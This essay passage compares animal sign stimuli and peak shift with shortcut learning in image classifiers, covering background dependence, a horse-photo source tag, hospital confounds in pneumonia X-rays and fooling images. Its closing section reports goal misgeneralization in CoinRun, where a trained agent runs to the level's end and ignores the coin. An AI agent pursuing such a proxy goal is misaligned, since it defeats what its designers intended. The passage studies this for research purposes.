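where ℓ is the score, *x* is the picture and *δ*ᵢ is the change made by covering patch *i*. VGG-16 came close to this rule for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed from it further, so the parts of a picture affected one another more.

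Patch-based evidence also affects how the suppression results can be interpreted. A 6 × 6 grid makes tiles about 37 pixels wide, and only 2 or 3% of possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely inside one tile. With a 3 × 3 grid, over 40% do. Even a network that ignored arrangement would therefore lose much of its usual evidence when a picture was cut into 36 tiles. The standard ResNet50's drop to 28% shows that it needs intact detail at about this scale, but not that it uses the arrangement of those details.

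Brendel and Bethge do not discuss animals, but in their networks, as in heterogeneous summation in animals, no part is essential and more of one cue can make up for less of another. Hailman made a comparison similar to the additivity test, between chicks' responses to the bill and head together and their responses to each alone. The combined effect was much larger than the sum of the separate effects, so in this respect the chicks were more like the deeper networks than like a BagNet.

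Herring gulls and BagNets are less alike in what they add together. The gulls seem to weigh a handful of properties, including some that belong to the whole egg, such as size and overall shape. A BagNet adds many weak pieces of local evidence and has no term for the object's size or outline. It also counts a repeated part each time it appears, as with the bicycle wheels, and nothing in the egg experiments suggests that gulls do this. Ewert's toads are even less like a BagNet. They respond to a bar according to whether its long axis lines up with its movement, and if the bar is much longer than a patch, no average over separate patches of a still picture could contain that information.

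## Whether the cue works without the object: backgrounds and watermarks

If a shortcut behaved like a sign stimulus, the cue would produce the response without the object, and the object would fail to produce it without the cue. Let *r*(*c*, *o*) be how often the response occurs, where *c* is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and *o* is the same for the object. The cue is sufficient to the extent that *r*(1, 0) is higher than *r*(0, 0), and necessary to the extent that *r*(0, 1) is lower than *r*(1, 1). Many experiments measure only two of these four rates, but sufficiency doesn't guarantee necessity, or the reverse. For example, a network that needs grass to recognize a cow may still not answer "cow" when shown a grassy field with no cow in it.

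### Lack's robins

European robins of both sexes have a red breast and defend a territory. In *The Life of the Robin*, the British ornithologist David Lack described his experiments with stuffed robins. According to Tinbergen's summary of the results, territory holders attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, which had a spotted brown breast. *Seeing red* (2011), a press release about later research on robins' plumage, adds that a violent hen attacked a stuffed bird with no head.

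Tinbergen gives no counts, and accounts differ on how general the effect was. He wrote that a red breast provokes furious attacks from any robin holding a territory, while the magazine Great British Life says only that some birds treated the feathers as they treated a stuffed robin. The young bird is also an imperfect test of whether red is necessary, because its breast was spotted as well as brown, and robins may not treat a bird that young as a rival.

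Red feathers don't always provoke a threat. Open Letters Monthly, a literary review, quotes Lack's observation that a cock robin does not threaten his own mate, although she also has a red breast. Lack concluded that the cock knew her individually, and warned against interpreting his behaviour too rigidly. He also thought Lorenz's views on such signals were probably too simple. Great British Life mentions a hen that attacked the empty space where the red feathers had been, so *r*(0, 0), the response when both the cue and the object are absent, was not always zero.

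### The tag on the horse pictures

The closest match to the robins among machine classifiers involves a line of text. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied two classifiers of photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a photographer's source tag near the bottom, which nobody had noticed when the collection became a benchmark.

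One classifier was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that is not a neural network. It describes small patches of the picture by the directions of their edges, summarizes the patches in each of eight overlapping areas, and computes a weighted sum of the summaries. The two scored almost the same on horses in an ordinary matched test. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

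To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers divided its score for a picture among the pixels. In some horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's largest shares fell on the tag. The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture and added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow.

| Picture | Fisher vector classifier, with tag | Fisher vector classifier, without tag |
|---|---|---|
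| Horse | Horse | Not a horse |
| Sports car | Horse | Not a horse |

The answer followed the cue in all four combinations of cue and object. Removing the tag from the horse picture barely changed the neural network's answer.

The table describes single edited pictures, not rates over a large set, and the meadow may have helped the tag make the classifier label the car a horse. The classifier can't have needed the tag to recognize horses in general, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and it could not have scored so well without recognizing many of those. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its pixel maps automatically and found that it also used the horse with its rider, and the hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions.

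They give two reasons for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for each area of the picture, so it can easily use a tag that repeatedly appears in one corner, much like the fully connected network that used position to sort stars from moons. The neural network had already learned about similar animals from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses.

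The network had its own shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the researchers filled out each one by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes this usually produced smooth strips of blue, which the network came to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the method of filling strongly affected its output. Nobody would find this cue by looking through the original photographs, because the filling created it.

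The Fisher vector classifier also used whole backgrounds. It recognized boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and a sail that hid some of the water counted against "boat". It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". In the neural network, the wreck's outline counted as evidence for "boat".

### Objects on the wrong background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used thousands of pictures to measure how backgrounds affect neural networks. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They tested the background alone by covering the rectangle containing the object with copies of the surrounding background. They tested the object without its usual background by cutting it out and pasting it onto the background of another picture.

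Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background can itself cause errors, so the researchers compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. They called the difference the background gap. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and another trained only on the nine classes.

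| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Both networks usually recognized the object on a random background, as the Waterbirds networks recognized birds on plain grey. They were much less accurate when shown only the background, especially the ImageNet network. Five networks trained on ImageNet scored between 11.9% and 20.7% on this test, so the weakest was barely better than guessing. Five trained on the nine classes scored between 41.5% and 45.7%. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference, but preliminary tests suggested that neither ImageNet's finer categories nor its larger size was responsible.

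Networks trained only on backgrounds got roughly 40 to 50% of pictures right. That figure shows how much information backgrounds contain, not how much of it an ordinary network uses. By another measure, about 35% of pictures needed their background, meaning that a network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was put on a random background. Some of those failures must come from the cutting and pasting, since accuracy also fell when the new background came from the right class.

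Individual backgrounds could have a far stronger effect. One insect background led a ResNet-50 to classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects pasted onto it as insects. For 87.5% of objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so they don't show a background's usual effect, but they do show that a background can override an object in plain view.

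Training can remove most of this dependence on backgrounds. A network trained on objects against random backgrounds scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone. When objects appeared against random backgrounds, it was 17.3 points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network. It did somewhat worse on the original pictures, where the background would have helped.

### Newer classifiers and degrees of mismatch

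Xiao and colleagues treated a background as either matching or not. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how far an object was from the kind of object that normally belongs in the scene. They took the distance from the last-layer weights of trained classifiers, which tend to be alike for similar categories. For categories *i* and *j* with lists of weights *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ, the distance is

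*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*ⱼ‖)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers averaged this over ten networks, after putting the values on a common scale.

Researchers removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, using software that fills the hole with plausible scenery, and checked the results for leftover parts of the object. They then pasted cut-out objects into these scenes at varying distances from the original object and tested 35 models, including CLIP models. Every model became less accurate as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant objects. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for the size and position of the pasted object.

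The object and the background were also tested separately. When the object appeared on a plain black, white or noisy background, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original pictures. When the object was removed, six representative models still named it correctly in 13.3% of pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories most similar to the right one, nearly nine times as many as expected by chance.

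Directly comparing these results with the 2020 ones can't show whether the effect has shrunk. Naming one of 1,000 categories is harder than naming one of nine, and filling in the object's outline preserves more of the scene than covering a whole rectangle. Both studies also tested a ResNet-50, so this isn't a comparison of old networks with new ones.

Comparisons within each study are more useful. Among Xiao and colleagues' networks trained on nine classes, the most accurate scored 45.7% on backgrounds alone and had a background gap of 13.0 points, while the least accurate scored 41.5% and had a gap of 22.0 points. Bersch and colleagues found that BEiT and ConvNeXt, both newer than ResNet-50, scored highest on backgrounds alone. Better classifiers thus seem to learn more from a background but depend on it less when the object is visible. For these classifiers, the background acts more like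 a sign stimulus when shown alone, but less like one when the object is present. The six representative models are designs from 2021 or earlier, however, and large chat models that accept pictures may behave differently.

Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal processing of a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches and combines their evidence into a single summary, which it uses to produce the final answer. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the right object but the summary did not. The right category was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two answers, based partly on how tightly the supporting patches clustered, corrected 4,277 such errors and made 456 correct answers wrong.

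This gives limited support to the view that networks hold more information than they use. The researchers chose the rule using the same pictures on which they measured its benefit. Also, most of the added errors at greater distances were of a different kind, in which few patches indicated the object.

### Animals at new camera sites

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave the example of a cow on a beach that is often used to illustrate shortcut learning. A commercial tagging service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The example tests the object without the cue, but does not include an empty pasture to test the cue without the object.

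Their main experiment used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Because the cameras stay in place, pictures from the same camera have nearly the same background. The researchers selected 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest and trained a network to recognize 15 kinds of animal, using some of the pictures from ten of the sites. They tested it on other pictures from those ten sites and on pictures from nine sites not used in training.

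| Pictures | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved the errors at both known and new sites, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at known sites. Background therefore can't easily explain the whole difference, although a rectangular crop still leaves some scenery around the animal. Sites also vary in lighting, camera type and the animal's distance from the camera. The overall mix of species was similar at known and new sites, so a difference in species probably wasn't the main cause.

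Researchers still use these pictures to study the problem. For instance, *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a wildlife recognition model on them and on photographs from the African savanna.

### X-rays from different hospitals

Medical images also have backgrounds, though less obvious ones. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used a third set, from Indiana, as an outside test. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and pneumonia labels were also applied more liberally there.

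The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Identifying the hospital can't help a network rank patients from the same hospital, so much of the higher combined AUC probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

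A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would do surprisingly well. If *p* is the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, *q* is the share of other X-rays that come from the NIH, and ties count as half, then

AUC = (*p* + *q*)/2

which has the same form as the accuracy of the invented grass detector. In the full collection *p* is 91.5% and *q* is 79.9%, giving 0.857. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for such a rule on the test X-rays.

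A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but it could also identify the hospital without the token. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Differences in scanning, processing or file compression may have left traces across the whole image.

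One network recognized the hospital accurately, but that doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the same information. To test whether it did, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
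|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on patients from the same hospitals, which is good evidence that they used the hospital as a cue. The apparent decline in Indiana is less certain because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Adding a fixed amount to the score of every patient from one hospital would not change the ranking of patients within Indiana. So if the decline is real, the networks either learned less about lungs or responded to hospital features that varied among Indiana's X-rays.

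Testing within one hospital doesn't entirely remove the problem. Another network told apart X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Even the score of 0.805 within Mount Sinai may therefore come partly from recognizing the department.

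### Marks and surroundings

The table sorts the main cases by the two tests. The study did not measure the pneumonia network's response to the hospital alone, so the hospital's entry under "cue without the object" is the score of a rule that uses only the hospital.

| Responder and cue | Cue without the object | Object without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Robin, red breast feathers | Attacked, by at least some birds | Ignored, in the case of a stuffed young bird |
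| Fisher vector classifier, source tag | Enough on an edited picture | Failed on an edited picture, but worked for many untagged horses |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, background | 17.8% right (guessing: 11.1%) | 76.3% right |
| Nine-class ResNet-50, background | 43.6% right (guessing: 11.1%) | 75.6% right |
| Six models from the 2026 study, background | 13.3% right (guessing: 0.1%) | 12 to 16 points below the original pictures |
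| Camera-trap network, familiar site | Outside the scope of the comparison | 59.0% right, against 80.9% at known sites |
| Pneumonia network, hospital | AUC of 0.861 for a hospital-only rule | AUC of 0.733 or 0.805 within one hospital |

The source tag is the cue most like the red feathers. It is small, looks much the same each time, and can be added or removed without changing the rest of the picture, so it suits something very like a dummy experiment. But the classifier that relied on the tag was not a neural network, so this case is not direct evidence about neural networks. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments with corner watermarks are better evidence that neural networks can learn such a cue, although the researchers added the watermarks themselves.

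Medical images contain small, unintended cues. Zech and colleagues mention the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network meant to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the drain instead, and then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

Even a tag or a drain is less closely tied to its object than a red breast is to a robin. An adult rival always has its red feathers, so the cue rarely misleads a robin unless an experimenter intervenes. But a photograph of a horse can easily lack a tag. A rule based on the tag alone would miss most of the horses in PASCAL VOC itself, which is probably why the classifier had other ways of recognizing them.

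Backgrounds are more like what behaviour researchers call context. They fill much of the picture, vary from one example to the next, and usually make an answer more or less likely. In animals, context can also change which response a sign stimulus produces. Tinbergen reported that a male stickleback attacks a red-bellied fish when he is on his own territory but flees from one when he is elsewhere. His surroundings do not replace the red belly as the stimulus, but for a network the background can itself be evidence for a category, and can be enough for a correct answer after the object has been removed.

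## Whether exaggerated cues get a stronger response

Gulls respond more strongly to some exaggerated cues, such as the banded red rod and oversized dummy eggs, than to the natural ones. A network that shared this tendency would give its highest score to a cue more exaggerated than any in its training data. Simple networks often do this, and the exceptions help explain why.

### Peak shift

An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus and not to a similar one often responds most strongly to a new stimulus, which differs from the rewarded one in the direction away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. In a 1959 experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist discuss in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres and gave each group a different unrewarded wavelength. The wavelength they responded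 to most shifted away from the unrewarded one, and it shifted further when the rewarded and unrewarded wavelengths were closer together. Training without an unrewarded wavelength produced no shift. Zebra finches show something similar without an experimenter's rewards. They learn early in life from their parents what each sex looks like, and males later prefer a beak colour that differs from their mother's in the direction away from their father's.

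The effect can be small. In an experiment in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees visited a new stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one itself.

In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed evidence from psychology and ethology and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, although a pigeon acquires the bias behind the first in training and a gull chick hatches with the preferences behind the second. They also found much the same patterns in animals from insects to mammals, so it is reasonable to look for a shared cause that doesn't depend on the details of any one nervous system.

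### One unit, one size

Even a network with a single unit can produce the effect. Suppose its input is an object's size, *x*, and its output is *wx* + *b*. If it is trained to output 0 at size 1 and 1 at size 2, the only exact solution is *w* = 1 and *b* = −1, which makes the output *x* − 1. At size 3 the output is 2, twice the output at size 2, although no training target was above 1.

A ceiling on the output can hide a stronger response to an exaggerated cue. If the output can't exceed 1 and a cue of size 2 already reaches that limit, size 3 gets the same response. Many networks instead use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 without reaching it. A sigmoid unit that gives 0.1 at size 1 and 0.9 at size 2 gives 0.9986 at size 3 and 0.99998 at size 4. The output still rises with size, but a researcher who counted yes-or-no answers would hardly notice the difference between sizes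 3 and 4.

Large negative examples can remove the effect altogether. Suppose the training data also include objects of size 3, with a target of 0. No straight line passes through all three points, but a network with two hidden units can compute

max(0, *x* − 1) − 2 · max(0, *x* − 2)

which gives 0 at size 1, 1 at size 2 and 0 at size 3, so the peak is at the trained size. The negative examples have to be in the right place, though. If the large ones are all of size 4, a network could fit them and still give its strongest response at size 3.

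### Networks on the animals' own tasks

In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained multi-layer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) on tasks that animals had faced in published experiments, then tested the networks on new stimuli. Like the animals, the networks generalized (responded to stimuli that resemble a familiar one), showed peak shift and responded more strongly to more intense stimuli.

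*How training and testing histories affect generalization* later showed that a simple network also reproduces how peak shift is affected by "errorless learning", in which the animal makes few mistakes during training, and by testing without reward. The researchers had developed the model to explain other findings, so this was a better test than fitting a model to existing results. But it does not show whether animals and networks compute their responses in the same way.

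*The Geometry of Stimulus Control* offers a reason why such different systems might share these biases. Ghirlanda and Enquist represent each stimulus as a list of how strongly it excites each receptor in a sense organ. The overlap between stimuli *a* and *b* is

*a* · *b* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*_N*b*_N

If *p* is the rewarded stimulus and *n* the unrewarded one, the response to a new stimulus *s* should rise with

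*D*(*s*) = *s* · *p* − *s* · *n*

A single unit whose weights are the differences between *p* and *n* computes exactly this quantity, so it is unsurprising that trained networks often follow the same rule.

The rule produces peak shift in this invented example. Each receptor in a row is tuned to a different wavelength, and each light excites one receptor at strength 1 and its two neighbours at 0.5. The rewarded light is centred on receptor 3 and the unrewarded light on receptor 4.

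| Light centred on | Overlap with rewarded light | Overlap with unrewarded light | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| Receptor 4 (unrewarded) | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Receptor 3 (rewarded) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Receptor 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Receptor 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The light on receptor 2 scores higher than the rewarded light, even though it only partly resembles it, because it has much less in common with the unrewarded light. If the unrewarded light moves to receptor 5, the rewarded light scores 1.25 and the light on receptor 2 scores 1.00, so the shift disappears. This agrees with Hanson's finding that the shift is larger when the rewarded and unrewarded wavelengths are closer together.

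The top row of the table contains a less obvious prediction, that the weakest response should go to a light beyond the unrewarded one. Pigeons usually respond so little to lights in this region that a further drop can't be seen. In 1965, Guttman first rewarded responses to 19 wavelengths, which raised responding across the whole range, and then found the predicted dip.

Intensity works differently, because a louder noise excites the same receptors more strongly instead of exciting different ones. Stimuli of increasing intensity then lie along a straight line, *s* = *n* + *x*(*p* − *n*), where *x* is 0 at the unrewarded stimulus and 1 at the rewarded one. Substituting this into the formula gives

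*D*(*s*) = *x*‖*p* − *n*‖² + a constant

Because the squared term is positive, the response keeps growing past the rewarded stimulus until the receptors reach their maximum response. The one-unit example is the same calculation with a single receptor. Experiments on rats fit the prediction in both directions. One group learned to respond to noise at 87 decibels and not at 78, and another learned the reverse. Both groups responded more as the noise moved from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one. An exaggerated cue therefore doesn't have to be louder or larger, and for the rats rewarded at 78 decibels it was a quieter noise.

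For evolved responses, it is harder to know what the animal's ancestors had to reject. Ringed plovers prefer dummy eggs with black speckles on white to their own eggs, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the nest's sandy background acts as the unrewarded stimulus, so an egg that contrasts more with it is supernormal. They call this provisional because the experimenters tried only one kind of artificial egg. A stronger test would include a dark egg with light speckles, which should do worse than a plain one. Trying the beetle trap colour that Santer and Akanyeti recommended, which is meant to look more leaf-like than a leaf, would test similar reasoning.

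The overlap rule ranks stimuli but doesn't predict how many pecks or key presses each one will get. It also accounts poorly for responses to tilted lines, which all overlap in the same small area near their centres. Animals trained on one angle nevertheless respond less the further a line's angle is from the trained one, as they do with wavelengths, so they must be using something more than raw receptor activity.

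### The dispute over hidden preferences

If recognition systems favour exaggeration, that bias might help explain peacocks' tails. According to most theories of such ornaments, females benefit from choosing showy males, for instance because only a healthy male can grow the ornament. Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, argued that signal recognition has "inevitable biases in response", which might be enough to drive the evolution of exaggerated traits. Researchers later called these biases hidden preferences, because they show only when a suitable new signal appears.

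Enquist and Arak simulated a female bird's visual system with small neural networks, each with a retina of 6 × 6 cells, ten hidden units and one output. They trained the networks to accept a crude picture of a long-tailed bird, which represented a male of the female's species, and to reject a similar picture with a shorter tail. The trained networks responded more strongly to a bird with an even longer tail than to the one they had been trained to accept.

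Critics in 1995 questioned whether such a simple model could support such a general conclusion. Cook asked in the title of his critique whether the result was an "artifact". Dawkins and Guilford argued that the networks might differ from real recognition systems in important ways, and that the networks' response to exaggerated signals might not closely parallel either peak shift or supernormal responses. According to *Modelling biases and biasing models*, which examines related work by Enquist and Arak on symmetrical signals, method received only cursory attention in the early debate.

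Kamo, Kubo and Iwasa (1998) tried to reproduce the 1993 result in a study that also forms a chapter of Kamo's thesis, *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology* (2000). They used the same network design and the same bird pictures. The networks had to accept a tail two squares long and reject a tail one square long. Enquist and Arak had not fully described their training, so Kamo and colleagues had to choose some details themselves. They trained the networks with a genetic algorithm, which changes a network's weights by simulated selection instead of by following the slope of a loss.

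1. Start with 20 networks that have random weights.
2. Show each network 150 pictures: 50 of the correct bird and 50 of the wrong one, shifted and rotated on the retina, and 50 drawn from a fixed set of 20 random patterns.
3. Add a point for each correct bird that a network accepts, and subtract one for each wrong bird or random pattern that it accepts.
4. Keep two copies of each of the ten best networks and discard the rest.
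5. Change about a tenth of the weights slightly at random, and repeat for 10,000 generations.

The final networks accepted the correct bird, whose tail was two squares long, 98.1% of the time and the wrong one 2.6% of the time. They often accepted a bird with a three-square tail, but significantly less often than the correct bird. Kamo and colleagues tried tails of intermediate length, made by shading one square grey, and the response still peaked at two squares. They found no supernormal stimulus and no peak shift.

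Acceptance was at 98.1%, which left little room for a stronger response. But this ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because the longer tail got a weaker response than the correct one, and a ceiling alone would have made the two equal.

The random patterns probably mattered more. In the main experiment, each had five to eight filled squares, so that networks couldn't pick out the correct bird by counting squares. These patterns acted somewhat like the large negative examples in the one-unit case, because a network that simply preferred more black would have accepted many of them and lost points. When Kamo and colleagues used random patterns with only two filled squares, the networks accepted a bird with extra-long wings about as often as the correct bird, which was the closest the study came to a supernormal stimulus. Without any random patterns, the networks accepted unfamiliar shapes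 more readily in general, but still preferred the correct bird.

Kamo and colleagues list other possible causes, including weaker selection in the original study or training that stopped too early. They also tested whether their own networks had lost the ability to generalize by training for too long, but found no sign of this. None of this shows what happened in 1993. The thesis calls the original result "completely wrong", which goes further than the evidence. The later experiments show that the bias isn't inevitable, but a different set of negative examples could well have produced it.

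Another chapter of the same thesis supports this milder reading. Kamo worked on it with Ghirlanda and Enquist, and this time exaggerated signals did evolve. The networks had ten receptors and learned to ignore a completely black signal while responding to one that began only slightly brighter. After each round of training, the simulation made a mutated copy of the bright signal and kept whichever version did better for the next generation. Signals became as bright as possible when brightness carried no penalty, and moderately bright when it did.

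The researchers compared networks that inherited their weights with networks that had to learn from scratch in each generation. When brightness carried a penalty, the learning networks led to more exaggerated signals, provided they had more than about 200 rounds of weight adjustment. This happened because bright signals were easier to tell from black in a limited time, and because trained networks responded most strongly to signals brighter than the one they had learned. With still more training, the signals became less exaggerated, but they remained brighter than those that evolved with inherited weights.

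These networks had to reject only blackness, so no training example counted against extra brightness. Their target response was 0.9 out of a possible 1, so a response could exceed the target. The bird networks had to reject patterns with many black squares, and their score rewarded accepting the correct bird every time. The two results are therefore compatible, and both fit the one-unit example of when to expect exaggeration. Biologists have kept the general idea. The review *Endless forms of sexual selection* lists peak shift and responses that rise without a peak among the possible sources of bias in animals that receive signals.

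### Images made to raise a score

Researchers can search for exaggerated cues more directly in image classifiers, because a program can change an image in any way that raises a category's score, rather than only stretching a known cue such as a tail. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2015 with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly altered images and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence. It produced "fooling images", which networks confidently label as familiar objects even though they are not pictures of anything. One version of the method changed pixels separately and produced patterns like television static, which networks labelled "robin" or "centipede". Another changed a compact set of instructions for generating the whole image and produced more regular patterns, such as parallel red lines that a network labelled "baseball".

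A classifier's high confidence in these images doesn't establish that they are supernormal. Its final step converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which creates a ceiling like the one in the one-unit example. With two categories, raw scores of 10 and 3 give the leading category a probability of 99.9%. Raising the 10 to 20 doubles that score but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the probability. An ordinary photograph of a baseball may also get close to 100%, so a fair test would compare the fooling image's raw scores with those of many photographs.

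A fooling image could exaggerate what people recognize, as the banded rod exaggerates a gull's bill, or it could exploit patterns that mean nothing to people, such as non-robust features. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this by showing people such images and asking them to guess the network's label. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of the regular patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time. In further experiments, Zhou and Firestone offered the network's second choice as the alternative, or all 48 labels at once. When they asked people what the image was, without mentioning a machine, the result was much the same. They concluded that human intuition is a better guide to a network's mistakes than researchers had assumed.

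In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and disagreed with them, partly because of how they had summarized the results. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, while Dujmović and colleagues calculated how often people agreed with it on average.

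| Test | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, name the image | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight static images, match one to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

A person guessing among 48 labels for 48 images would get one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as above chance. Half of those with exactly one match also counted. If everyone guessed, about 45% of participants would still count as above chance, made up of the roughly 26% who would get two or more matches and half of the roughly 37% who would get exactly one. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on half the images or more.

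Agreement also varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. It was high for a few that plainly resembled the named object, such as one that looked like a chain-link fence, but at or below chance for 21 of the 48. Zhou and Firestone found that the network's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of images, whereas Dujmović and colleagues found that its average rank was ninth or tenth. Both figures can be right, because a minority of images with very low ranks would pull the average down.

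Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using broad features such as colour to rule out unlikely labels, so they tested ten of the images with alternatives that shared those features. AlexNet had labelled one image, which contained a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano", so the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People could use the orange curve to judge roughly what kind of thing to choose, while the network picked "volcano" from 1,000 categories with more than 99% confidence.

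Another experiment compared several fooling images that the evolutionary algorithm had made for each of the same ten categories. The researchers used a preliminary study to find the images that people thought looked most and least like the named object. People chose the network's label well above chance for the best images and significantly below chance for the worst. So some of the patterns that raise a category's score look like caricatures of the object, but others made by the same method look more like something else.

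## Whether agents react to a cue or pursue a goal: level layout

A classifier gives one answer per picture, but an agent in a game takes many actions in a row. If the agent ends up in the wrong place, it may have reacted to cues on the screen at each step, or it may have been heading for a destination and adjusting its route.

The greylag goose's egg retrieval is the standard animal example of a reaction. When an egg lies just outside her nest, the goose stretches out her neck, puts the underside of her bill behind the egg and draws it back. Lorenz and Tinbergen reported in 1938 that if someone takes the egg away after the movement has begun, she keeps drawing her bill back. She would stop if she were adjusting each part of the movement to bring the egg home. While the egg is there, she also moves her bill from side to side to stop it rolling away, but these corrections cease when it is gone.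 Even this reaction includes some steering, so it helps to ask which parts of an agent's behaviour change when its surroundings change.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still avoided enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

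Each level has a different layout, so the agent could not have done this by repeating a fixed series of moves. In that respect its behaviour is more flexible than the goose's pull. But its network has no memory. It picks each action from the current screen alone, so it can't be completing a movement it began earlier. A rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" could produce the whole run even if the agent had no destination.

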